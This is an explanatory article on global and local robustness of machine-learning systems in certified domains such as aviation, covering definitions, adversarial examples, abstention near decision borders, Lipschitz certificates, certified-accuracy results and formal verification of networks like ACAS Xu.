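# Global and local robustness of machine-learning systems: definitions, measurement and unknown inputs

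## Two meanings of robustness

In machine learning, "robustness" refers to two properties. A system is globally robust if it keeps performing its intended function when its inputs are abnormal or of a kind that nobody foresaw. It is locally robust around a particular input if every nearby input produces the same or an equivalent output. Both properties are important to people who build aircraft, trains and cars, because a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can predict from its code how it will react to something new.

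*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper from a working group of DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French and Canadian research programme. The group had members from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the railway company SNCF and other organisations. It listed eight properties that a machine-learning system should have before anyone could certify it, that is, vouch for it against an agreed set of rules. Robustness is the only property on the list with two definitions, labelled "Global" and "Local", which have quite different histories.

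### Basic terms

One example of a machine-learning system is a runway detector, which receives images from a camera in an aircraft's nose and outputs either "runway" or "no runway". Its developers collect many images, and people attach the right answer, called a label, to each. The labeled images are the training data. The detector's model is a mathematical function that turns an image into an answer. A learning program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. A model that puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories is called a classifier.

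Most of the research concerns neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to the result. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural-network classifier as computing a number for each label, called the confidence, and outputting the label with the highest confidence.

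The specification is the set of written requirements for what the detector must do, how often it may be wrong, and under which conditions. Those conditions make up the operating domain. According to the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), a self-driving car's operating domain covers geography, road types, speeds, weather and the law, and the car may drive only where its developers have tested it adequately. A whole aircraft system and the learned component inside it can have different operating domains, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers developers a tabular language for describing both.

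### Working correctly under bad conditions

Global robustness comes from ordinary software engineering. The 2010 vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 defines robustness as how far a system or one of its parts can work correctly "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, reproduces this definition in *Robustness (glossary)* (2025). DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a very similar definition, which Delseny and colleagues report as the extent to which software continues to operate correctly "despite abnormal inputs and conditions".

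To meet the aviation standard's definition of robustness, engineers write requirements for how the software should react to bad inputs. Reviewers check that the design and the code contain the protective mechanisms, and testers feed in invalid values, simulate failures of the input data and make time counters overflow.

Both definitions depend on the word "correctly", and so on a specification of correct behaviour. A draft standard on assessing neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines robustness more loosely, as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), quantifies this idea as r = E(S) − E(S′), where E is the probability that a system gives the right answer, S is the undisturbed system, and S′ is the same system with some disturbance. A system with a small r counts as robust.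 But a runway detector that is right half the time, in both fog and sunshine, has r = 0 even though it is too unreliable for any pilot to use. Global robustness therefore has to mean that the system can do its job in the first place and continues to do it when disturbed.

### Abnormal inputs and unknown inputs

Delseny and colleagues add a category that the older software definitions do not mention. They divide the inputs a system must withstand into abnormal ones, such as sensor failure, and unknown ones, such as "unspecified conditions".

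An abnormal input lies outside normal operation but is of a kind that people can identify in advance. An aircraft's speed sensor, for example, supplies a single number. Engineers know which values are possible in flight and how such a sensor usually fails: it sticks at zero, freezes at its last reading, or jumps by more than any aircraft could accelerate. They can write a requirement for each case (discard the value, switch to another sensor, warn the crew), and a tester can inject each fault and check whether the software meets the requirement. The procedures of DO-178C suit this case well.

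An example of an unknown input is the image from a car's camera when the car is behind a lorry carrying traffic lights, some of them lit. Each element of the scene is ordinary, but no one thought of the combination, so no requirement covers it and no tester tried it. Engineers cannot use a range check either, because the input is millions of pixel values, each valid by itself. Delseny and colleagues draw the same contrast between failed speed or temperature sensors and the detection of pedestrians, where the input space is too large for anyone to define exactly what an abnormal condition would be.

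Whether an input is unknown depends on what people know and have recorded, not on the picture itself. Once an engineer has recorded the lorry and its traffic lights, the case becomes a named abnormal input with its own test. ISO/IEC describe a "bottom-up" process of this sort, in which developers collect data on failures in the field to find previously unknown categories of disturbance. Each discovery leaves one fewer unknown, but nobody can say how many remain.

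"Unknown" and "outside the operating domain" mean different things. The draft standard describes a speech recogniser whose developers intend it for the German of Germany. Austrian German is outside its domain, but anyone can name it, collect recordings of it and measure how well the recogniser handles it. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute lists fog, in-flight icing and a scratched lens as threats to flight automation, and these too are inputs that an engineer can name and test. The lorry is an unknown input, but it may be on a motorway in clear weather, well inside the domain of the car behind it.

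The problem of unknown inputs is linked to the reason developers use machine learning, which is that some tasks cannot be completely defined in rules. Delseny and colleagues observe that this makes the technique attractive but also makes robustness hard to achieve, because part of the system's behaviour comes from the training data and cannot be traced to any requirement.

### The same answer for similar inputs

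Local robustness has a shorter history, starting with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of quite different photographs, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich". They named the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes, or perturbations, as "small but intentionally worst-case", and note that the network gives its wrong answers with high confidence.

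The discovery contradicted a rarely stated assumption that a model that generalises well to new images would also give the right answer for images very close to one it already handles correctly. Local robustness is this assumption expressed as a checkable property.

Checking it requires a measure of how close two inputs are. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, and the distance between two images x and x′, written ‖x − x′‖, combines the differences between their lists. Zhang and colleagues name three common ways to do this: counting the pixels that differ (p = 0), taking the straight-line distance (p = 2), or taking the largest difference at any single pixel (p = ∞).

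The choice of p can determine which of two changes counts as smaller. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, brightening one pixel by 0.5 gives distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for p = 0, 2 and ∞. Brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives distances of 10,000, 1 and 0.01. The change to the whole image is therefore one-fiftieth the size of the single-pixel change when p = ∞, but twice its size when p = 2. Delseny and colleagues treat such measures as the analyst's choice, and doubt that anyone can design a good one for inputs as large as images.

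With a distance in hand, the definition takes one line. In the version of Katz and colleagues, a network N is δ-locally-robust at the point x₀ if

for every x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀).

N(x) is the label that the network outputs for x, and δ, the radius, is the largest change under consideration. In words: every input within δ of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. (Notation varies. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, has ε for the radius.)

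The formula does not include the correct label of x₀. According to Katz and colleagues, the formula has two main drawbacks. First, it covers only a single point, while a network has infinitely many possible inputs, and a result at one may not hold at another. Second, someone has to choose δ for each point. An image deep inside the region of "runway" images should tolerate a fairly large change, but for an image near the border with "no runway", a tiny δ may be the most one can require.

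Requiring identical labels is also the strictest reading of "equivalent". Katz and colleagues prefer a version that allows each confidence to change by less than a tolerance ε when the input changes. They tested it on one of the networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, at five arbitrary points with δ fixed at 0.018. Raising only ε increased the number of points that passed from three at 0.01 to four at 0.02 and all five at 0.03.

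### Why neither property implies the other

A runway detector that outputs "no runway" for every image never finds a runway, yet it is locally robust at every point and for every δ, because N(x) = N(x₀) for any two images. Two papers, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) and *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023), go further and conclude that only degenerate or trivial classifiers of this kind can be locally robust at every point, because of the borders between labels.

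A less extreme case is more likely in practice. A detector that mistakes a taxiway for a runway in one image may make the same mistake in every similar image. A proof of local robustness at the first image would then be valid, but it would guarantee that the detector makes the same mistake on nearby images.

The evidence in the other direction is experimental. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it misread only 1.64% of its test set. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training images, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, its error rate was 0%. Yet adversarial changes to the same images, with an average size of only 0.058, reduced its accuracy to zero. A network can therefore perform well on its task and tolerate random noise, but fail completely under smaller changes computed to mislead it. Szegedy and colleagues attribute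 this to adversarial examples lying in "pockets" of the input space so improbable that random sampling around an image hardly ever finds them.

A specification might require a runway detector to find the runway in 999 of 1,000 approaches, across all the weather and light in its operating domain and with a dirty lens or a dead pixel. A detector could meet that requirement even if an invisible change would flip its answer on many of the images it gets right, because weather and dirt are unlikely to produce exactly that change.

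A detector that anyone can flip arguably fails at its intended function, and the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute warns that wrong reactions to slight perturbations can make a system unsafe. Whether this argument holds depends on the operating domain. If the domain includes people who want to deceive the detector, withstanding them is part of its intended function, and a local failure that they can exploit is also a global failure. Delseny and colleagues list malicious changes to an image among the perturbations that a model should withstand, along with sensor noise and data from degraded sensors. The argument is much weaker for a camera whose images no outsider can alter.

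The two properties overlap. Slight sensor noise is both a small change and a disturbance that the system must withstand, so local robustness around inputs that the system already handles correctly provides some global robustness, in the region closest to known data. Delseny and colleagues note that small deviations from known inputs are only a subset of the unknown ones. The lorry with its traffic lights, for example, need not be a small deviation from anything in the training data.

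### Three uses of "global"

The word "global" causes most of the confusion in this vocabulary because authors use it in at least three senses. All three appear in the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. Its list of properties defines global robustness as the ability to perform the intended function under abnormal or unknown inputs. Its chapter on robustness uses the term for the combined effect of many deviations at once. These may be in the input data or in "any design choice" or internal setting of the system, such as the slight rounding of a network's internal numbers when engineers load it onto an aircraft's computer. Where the white paper discusses a program for proving properties of networks, the term has its usual meaning in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically.

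That third meaning extends local robustness from one fixed input and its neighbours to pairs of inputs anywhere in a region. Katz and colleagues require that any two inputs in the region within δ of each other have outputs that differ by less than ε. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* uses the same idea for a whole rectangular input space. The definition doesn't refer to an intended function, so the program that always outputs "no runway" satisfies it.

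| Who calls it "global robustness" | What has to hold | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Delseny and colleagues, list of properties | The system performs its intended function under abnormal or unknown inputs | Global robustness |
| Katz and colleagues, and verification papers generally | Similar inputs get similar outputs over a whole region or the whole input space | Consistency everywhere |
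| Delseny and colleagues, chapter on robustness | The system's behaviour holds up under several deviations at once, design choices included | Combined deviations |

In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) searched more than 3,000 documents, analysed over 400 papers, and found no agreed definition of global robustness even within research on neural networks. Of the definitions they list, one compares any two neighbouring inputs, another lets the classifier refuse to answer near a border between labels, a third sets a separate bound for each category, and a fourth amounts to a statistical profile of local robustness at many test inputs. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, finds robustness in general "conceptually ambiguous". It attributes this partly to copyright, which keeps the official standards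 from being freely available, so researchers often work from other definitions.

Later papers add further definitions. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines "total statistical robustness" as the average of a local measure over the inputs that a model is likely to receive. This average can be high even when robustness is very poor for some inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) weakens an earlier definition, which required that no small change turn a confident answer into any different answer. Even networks that seemed secure did not meet that requirement. The new definition permits a switch to an unsure answer, on the grounds that a person might inspect unsure answers anyway.

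In practice, the term is used even more loosely. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), it is common to "estimate" global robustness by checking local robustness around a set of chosen inputs, with no guarantee about the surroundings of any other input. This can be a sensible way to compare two networks. But in such a paper, "globally robust" describes only how a network responds to small changes to certain images, not what the system does when a sensor fails or a lorry carrying traffic lights pulls out in front of it.

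## Mathematical limits on consistency

Katz and colleagues define consistency everywhere with two numbers, the radius δ and the tolerance ε. A network N is consistent on a region D of its input space if

for all x₁, x₂ in D: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ ⇒ |C(N, x₁, ℓ) − C(N, x₂, ℓ)| < ε for every label ℓ.

C(N, x, ℓ) is the network's confidence in label ℓ for input x. D may be the whole input space, so developers choose δ and ε once rather than for each image. Together, δ and ε limit how steeply confidence can rise. For example, if both are 0.1, confidence in a label cannot rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1, because each of the ten steps of 0.1 changes the confidence by less than 0.1.

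The formula puts no condition on the label that the network outputs. Two neighbouring images may have "runway" confidences of 0.51 and 0.49, well within a tolerance of 0.1, yet the detector labels one "runway" and the other "no runway". Yacine Izza and Joao Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, object to the definition for this reason, since users of a classifier act on its label. They prefer the stricter requirement that any two inputs within δ of each other get the same label, but no useful classifier can meet it.

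### Why labels cannot be stable everywhere

Suppose a detector outputs "runway" for some images and "no runway" for others, and that its input space is connected, meaning that a continuous path leads from any image to any other. Images with brightness values between 0 and 1 form such a space, because any image can fade gradually into any other. The proof has four steps.

1. Choose an image a that the detector labels "runway" and an image b that it labels "no runway", and draw a path between them.
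2. Take the image halfway along the path. Its label differs from that of a or from that of b, so at least one half of the path still has different labels at its two ends. Keep that half.
3. Repeat the halving without end. The remaining stretch shrinks towards a single image, x*.
4. The image x* has only one label. But any distance around x*, however small, contains a stretch of path with different labels at its ends, and so contains an image with a different label from x*.

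The detector is therefore not locally robust at x* for any δ greater than zero.

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a classifier whose input is a single number. They gave a standard learning program five examples: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one category, and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The program placed the border at about 0.6946 and classified all five correctly. The classifier is locally robust at 0.7 for any δ below about 0.0054, but at the border it is not locally robust for any positive δ.

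The argument also applies to digital images. A camera records brightness in whole steps, so a path between two images with different labels is a series of small jumps, and at least one of those jumps changes the label. According to Izza and Marques-Silva, the negative result holds for such inputs whenever δ is at least one step.

The proof does not apply to images far from any border. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson show in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if a classifier is locally robust with radius δ at two points with different labels, the points must be more than 2δ apart. Otherwise the point midway between them would lie within δ of both and would need both labels. A classifier can be locally robust at every image in a test set if images with different labels are more than 2δ apart.

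### Refusing to answer near the border

Suppose a detector's input is a single number, equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, and the label changes from "no runway" to "runway" at 0. If δ is 0.1, the inputs −0.04 and 0.04 are within δ of each other, since they are 0.08 apart, but their labels differ.

If the detector instead gives no answer for inputs from −0.05 to 0.05, every input that still gets "no runway" is below −0.05 and every input that still gets "runway" is above 0.05. The two are more than 0.1 apart, so no neighbours get contradictory answers. The unanswered band is 0.1 wide in a range of 2, so this consistency requires giving no answer for 5% of the inputs.

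Leino and colleagues turn this into a general method. They add an output that amounts to "cannot certify" and require only that inputs within δ of each other never get different ordinary labels. They prove that refusing every input within δ/2 of a border is enough. In the example, an attacker can still turn "runway" into a refusal by moving an input from 0.06 to 0.04, but no change of 0.1 or less can turn "runway" into "no runway".

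How often the detector refuses depends on where the inputs lie. If most of them were close to 0, it would refuse most of the time, and a classifier that always refuses satisfies the requirement. A pilot or another system must also be able to take over after a refusal. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on classifiers built from decision trees, objects that this property cannot be used to judge existing classifiers, because they were not trained to refuse. It also describes a way to add refusals to any classifier after training.

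### Exempting unsure answers or unlikely images

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ordinary labels but requires consistency only for confident answers. Each label gets a confidence between 0 and 1, and the confidences sum to 1. If the highest confidence for an input exceeds a threshold κ, every input within a stated tolerance of it on each feature must get the same label.

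Suppose the one-number detector's confidence in "runway" is (1 + x)/2, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 1. For any input within 0.1 of the border, the winning confidence is at most 0.55. With a confidence threshold of κ = 0.55, every input covered by the requirement keeps its label under a change of 0.1. The detector still labels the other 10% of inputs, but without that guarantee.

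This approach relies on low confidence near borders. Networks often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence, and a network with many such errors will fail the test even at a high κ. A network that is rarely confident can pass even though the requirement applies to almost none of its answers. Athavale and colleagues proved the property for a small credit-risk network above a confidence of 0.75. Such a result is much more informative with the share of real inputs for which the network's confidence exceeds the threshold.

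Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, require consistency only on realistic images. They use generative models, which are networks that turn lists of random numbers, called noise, into images, and train one for each handwritten digit. A classifier passes if, for a stated share of randomly drawn noise lists, it correctly labels every image generated from noise within δ of that list. Because each generator draws a known digit, this definition requires correct labels, which the formula of Katz and colleagues does not. It also measures similarity between noise lists instead of between images, so images that count as similar usually look alike, but their pixels may differ by more than δ.

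However, the guarantee covers only images that the generator produces. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, and four of the images were unrecognisable or misread, so even a perfect classifier should not be expected to agree with this generator every time. A classifier's score also depends on the choice of generator. One classifier scored 99.79% on the usual test images, 98.89% on images from a generator trained on standard digits, and 92.82% when the generator's training data included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. But two generators trained in the same way on separate sets of images gave roughly the same results, so the kind of training data seems to matter more than the particular images. This is a problem for unknown inputs, because a generator that has never had a lorry carrying traffic lights in its training data is unlikely to produce an image of one.

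### The margin rule

To refuse at the right moments, a detector needs a quick way to establish that the nearest border is more than δ away. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

In other words, f never changes by more than K per unit of change in its input.

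Let m(x) be the score for "runway" minus the score for "no runway", so that the detector outputs "runway" when m(x) is positive. If m has Lipschitz constant K, then for every x′ within δ of x,

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − K‖x − x′‖ ≥ m(x) − Kδ.

If m(x) is greater than Kδ, the right-hand side is positive, and the network still labels x′ "runway". The certified radius is therefore m(x)/K, and no change smaller than this can alter the label. With a lead of 3 and K = 2, the radius is 1.5. A network with more than two labels needs the same check against each of the other labels. If K limits each score separately, the lead can shrink by up to 2K per unit of change, because one score may fall while the other rises.

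For the one-number detector, the two confidences are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They differ by x and K is 1, so the rule gives a radius of |x|, exactly the distance to the border. In a real network the rule usually underestimates this distance, because K is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space and the slope around a particular image may be much gentler. On the border itself the lead is zero and so is the radius, as the impossibility proof requires. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, points out that only the scores can have a Lipschitz constant, because the label of any classifier with more than one label jumps at a border.

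Engineers can get an upper limit for K by working out the most each layer can stretch a change and multiplying the results. In an ordinarily trained network, this product is usually too large to be useful. Leino and colleagues found it to be more than ten million for a network that classifies small photographs. At that value, even a lead of 10 would guarantee a radius of no more than a millionth. They then trained a network with an extra output, "cannot certify", which always counted as wrong. Training could reduce errors only by making answers both correct and certifiable, and the limit on K fell to 15.8.

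More recent designs fix K at 1 from the start, for example by using layers that rotate a list of numbers without stretching it. Computing the certificate then takes a single run of the network. This does not work for standard attention layers, the central component of the transformer networks behind today's language models, because there is no limit on how much their output can change per unit of change in the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

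### What the trained networks achieved

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Many papers report it for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, at a straight-line distance of 36/255. This radius is very small, since changing all 3,072 numbers in a photograph by two-thirds of a single brightness step (out of 255) is enough to reach it.

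Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, reported a clear improvement on the 2021 figures. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, then trained much larger networks, and their results appear to be the best of this kind from 2025 and 2026.

| Network, tested on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
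|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, as measured by Leino and colleagues | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| Leino and colleagues | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Lai and colleagues | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, with extra computer-generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% |

With ordinary training, the margin rule certified 0.0% of the images, but an actual attack still left 31.9% correctly classified. The true share that would withstand any attack lies somewhere between the two, so the 0.0% does not mean that an attacker could flip every image.

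Accuracy and certified accuracy are both considerably lower on harder tasks and at larger radii. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Hu and colleagues reached an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. They trained a separate network for a radius of 1, and it reached 41.0% and 22.4%.

A certificate for one measure of distance also guarantees little under another. When Lai and colleagues allowed an attacker to change every colour value by up to 8/255, their network's accuracy fell to 21.0%. The methods they list for certifying against such changes reached at most 35.3%, with accuracies of around 50% on unaltered images.

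### When the answer ought to change

Certified accuracy compares the model's answer with the true label only at the test image and assumes that the true label is the same throughout the surrounding region.

This assumption can fail. Airports mark a closed runway with a large painted cross, which takes up very few pixels in an image taken from far away. A detector of usable runways that ignores all changes that small will ignore the cross.

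In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that networks are both too sensitive to changes that do not matter for the task and too insensitive to many that do. For almost any image in two standard collections, they could alter the content that determines its category without changing the activity inside the network. They attribute this partly to the usual training objective, which does not train a network to use all the relevant evidence once some of it is enough to pick the right label.

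Training for robustness can make a network less sensitive to changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits so that their meaning changed but the network's answer did not. Against networks trained to resist small changes, including networks with certificates, this could reduce true accuracy to the level of random guessing. The certificates still correctly guaranteed stability within the chosen region, but the region was poorly chosen, because a fixed distance between pixel values does not match the differences that matter to a person reading a digit.

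A detector that makes mistakes can have higher certified accuracy than one that makes none. Suppose again that inputs are uniform from −1 to 1 and δ = 0.1, but the true label is now "runway" everywhere except between 0 and 0.02, where the runway is closed. A detector that labels every input correctly is not locally robust in the closed strip or within 0.1 of it. That region contains 11% of the inputs, so the detector is both correct and robust on 89%. A detector that always outputs "runway" misses every closed runway, yet it is both correct and robust on 99% of inputs.

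### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In the closed-runway example, the detector has to give up some accuracy to get the higher robust score. In the earlier example, with a single border at 0, at most 90% of inputs can be both correct and robust at δ = 0.1, but that border gives both the highest accuracy and the highest robust score. The impossibility proof alone therefore doesn't imply that robust classifiers must be less accurate.

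In practice, more robust networks are often less accurate. The robust network of Leino and colleagues was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, and Hu and colleagues lost 16 points on ImageNet when they trained for the larger radius. Hu and colleagues also compared designs on CIFAR-10. An older design called AOL had the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, at 49.0%, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%. Their own larger network had a certified accuracy of 43.3% and an ordinary accuracy of 85.0%.

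The argument that robustness need not reduce accuracy depends on the categories being well separated. Leino and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Yang and colleagues that scores with a limited slope around the data are enough to classify such categories robustly. They also prove that if a classifier's local slopes are enough to certify a finite set of images, then another classifier exists that gives the same answers and certifies the same images with a single slope limit, K, for the whole input space. They construct it by making the score grow with distance from the border between categories. But they concede that training may not find such a network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would classify new images correctly.

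Some of the measured loss seems to come from the networks rather than the task. When Hu and colleagues made their network four times as wide, in a test on 400 ImageNet categories at a radius of 1, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Size alone was not enough on CIFAR-10, where enlarging the networks further kept improving accuracy but began to lower certified accuracy, until they added the generated images.

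The most plausible reading is that both sides are right about different data. The loss is a shortcoming of current networks and training when images with different true labels are more than 2δ apart, but some of it is unavoidable when they are closer. The painted cross suggests that a few of these closer cases will occur in runway detection.

### The objection to certification

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much harsher conclusion from the impossibility proof, arguing that nobody can certify the robustness of any useful classifier. They also criticise an annual competition for verification programs, which tests networks around randomly sampled images, and call any results that indicate robustness "necessarily incorrect". In their own experiments, they searched for neighbouring inputs with different labels and found some in every search that finished within an hour, even at δ = 0.001.

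They are right about the wording of some definitions. They mainly criticize a 2019 definition by Cohen and colleagues, which states a guarantee "for any input x". Taken literally, that includes inputs on the border, where no guarantee is possible. Brau and colleagues still use similar wording in 2026. They call a classifier certifiable if a program can return a non-zero radius for a given input, although their formula gives zero on a border.

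The objection to the competition is less convincing, because a proof of local robustness at one runway image remains valid even if there is a border elsewhere in the input space. The objection does apply to anyone who takes a thousand such proofs as evidence that the network is robust at every possible image.

Izza and Marques-Silva also address the objection that border inputs hardly ever occur, so developers need only consider inputs that resemble their data. They respond that developers have to infer which inputs are likely from a tiny fraction of the input space and may get it wrong, and that an unlikely input can still occur. They leave to future work the option of ruling out impossible inputs explicitly. The proof could fail altogether if such rules removed every path between the labels, but someone would have to write the rules down, and for images that is about as hard as defining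 a runway.

The "cannot certify" answer is a better reply. Izza and Marques-Silva accept that it changes the problem, but object that it replaces checking a finished classifier with a special way of training one. With this answer allowed, the guarantee against contradictory labels covers the whole input space and needs no assumption about which inputs are likely. The rate of refusals, however, depends on the inputs. If a new camera or an unfamiliar airport produced more images near the decision boundary, a detector that refused 5% of the time in tests could refuse far more often in service.

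## Formal verification of trained networks

The margin rule certifies almost nothing about an ordinarily trained network because its limit on the network's slope is far too loose. A verifier is a program that analyzes a trained network's arithmetic to answer a precise question, such as whether any image within δ of x₀ gets a different label. The network needs no special training, and the answer is exact in principle, but the verifier often runs out of time before finding it.

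### How a verifier settles a question

Most verifiers handle networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, x, and outputs max(0, x). It is active when x is positive, and inactive otherwise. If every unit's state were fixed, the network would be a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. Verification is difficult because the states depend on the network's input.

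*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* includes a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLUs:

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, output = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

Suppose this network is a toy runway detector that answers "runway" whenever its output is below 1.25. At x₀ = (0.5, 0.5), a is 1, b is 0 and the output is 1, so the detector answers "runway". We want to know whether that answer stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.1.

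1. **Encode the network and the negated property.** The verifier looks for a violation. It writes down the equations above, the limits 0.4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.6 and 0.4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.6, and the condition that the output is at least 1.25. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the detector is locally robust at x₀ for δ = 0.1.
2. **Bound each neuron.** Within these limits a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the first ReLU is always active and the verifier can replace it with a. But b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second ReLU is undecided and its output may be anything from 0 to 0.2. Adding the two maximums gives 1.4, which is above 1.25 and proves nothing.
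3. **Tighten the bounds.** The figure of 1.4 is too high because a reaches 1.2 only when x₂ is 0.6, while b reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.4. To keep track of such links, the verifier encloses the undecided ReLU with a straight line: for b between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(b) is never more than 0.5b + 0.1. The output is then at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1, which cannot exceed 1.3. This is still above 1.25. The suspicious input is (0.6, 0.6), but when the verifier runs the real network on it, the output is only 1.2. It was a false alarm.
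4. **Split the undecided neuron into cases.** If b ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and the total is x₁ + x₂, at most 1.2. If b ≥ 0, the total is a + b = 2x₁, again at most 1.2. Neither case reaches 1.25, so the property holds.

With a radius of 0.15, the same procedure finds a real counterexample. The input (0.65, 0.5) gives a = 1.15, b = 0.15 and an output of 1.3. Katz and colleagues point out that a verifier can find the largest safe radius by binary search, repeating the check with larger or smaller values of δ. In this example, every radius below 0.125 is safe.

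The procedure can also time out. Each split turns one problem into two, so k undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, and the verifier may have to bound and split again within each, a loop known as branch and bound. A timeout is no evidence of whether the network is robust or has a counterexample that the verifier did not reach.

### What the complexity results cover

A better algorithm is unlikely to eliminate the exponential growth. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that, even for simple properties of ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Running the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can always find one, or rule them all out, in a time that grows only moderately with network size.

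The result applies to ReLU networks and to properties expressible as linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. Local robustness fits this form if distance is the largest change at any single pixel or the sum of all the changes. Straight-line distance does not fit directly because it involves squares, and neither does a confidence between 0 and 1, which networks usually compute with exponentials. Such questions are no easier to answer, but a verifier built for linear constraints has to approximate them.

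Global robustness, as Katz and colleagues define it, belongs in theory to the same class of verification problem as local robustness. A violation is a pair of inputs to one network, which is equivalent to a single input to two copies of the network side by side. The extra difficulty comes from the larger size of the problem.

NP-completeness also concerns the worst case, so it does not predict how long a particular check will take. In the next example, checks on a single small network take from five seconds to more than ten hours.

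### ACAS Xu

When Katz and colleagues wrote their papers in 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype consisted of 45 neural networks, intended to run on board. Their inputs describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and their outputs are advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can stay on its present course, and the other advisories are instructions to turn.

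Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs, in six layers of 50. These networks are tiny by image-recognition standards, but earlier dedicated verifiers had handled only networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, avoids most of these cases by splitting a ReLU into two cases only when it has to. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It solves the linear part of the problem with the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, and then repairs the violations one at a time. It also derives tighter bounds as it runs, which often show that a ReLU can be in only one state.

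Some of the properties they proved specify the right advice. For example, the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. Both properties cover every combination of inputs in a region and come from knowledge of flying. These proofs are much closer to global robustness than a proof of local robustness is, because they test part of the network's intended function.

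The table gives the running times, without parallel computing, for the local robustness checks that Katz and colleagues reported on one of the 45 networks at δ = 0.018.

| Point | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails, 5 s | Fails, 7,548 s | Holds, 38,161 s |
| 2 | Holds, 1,272 s | Holds, 989 s | Holds, 747 s |
| 3 | Holds, 460 s | Holds, 480 s | Holds, 400 s |
| 4 | Fails, 17 s | Holds, 774 s | Holds, 512 s |
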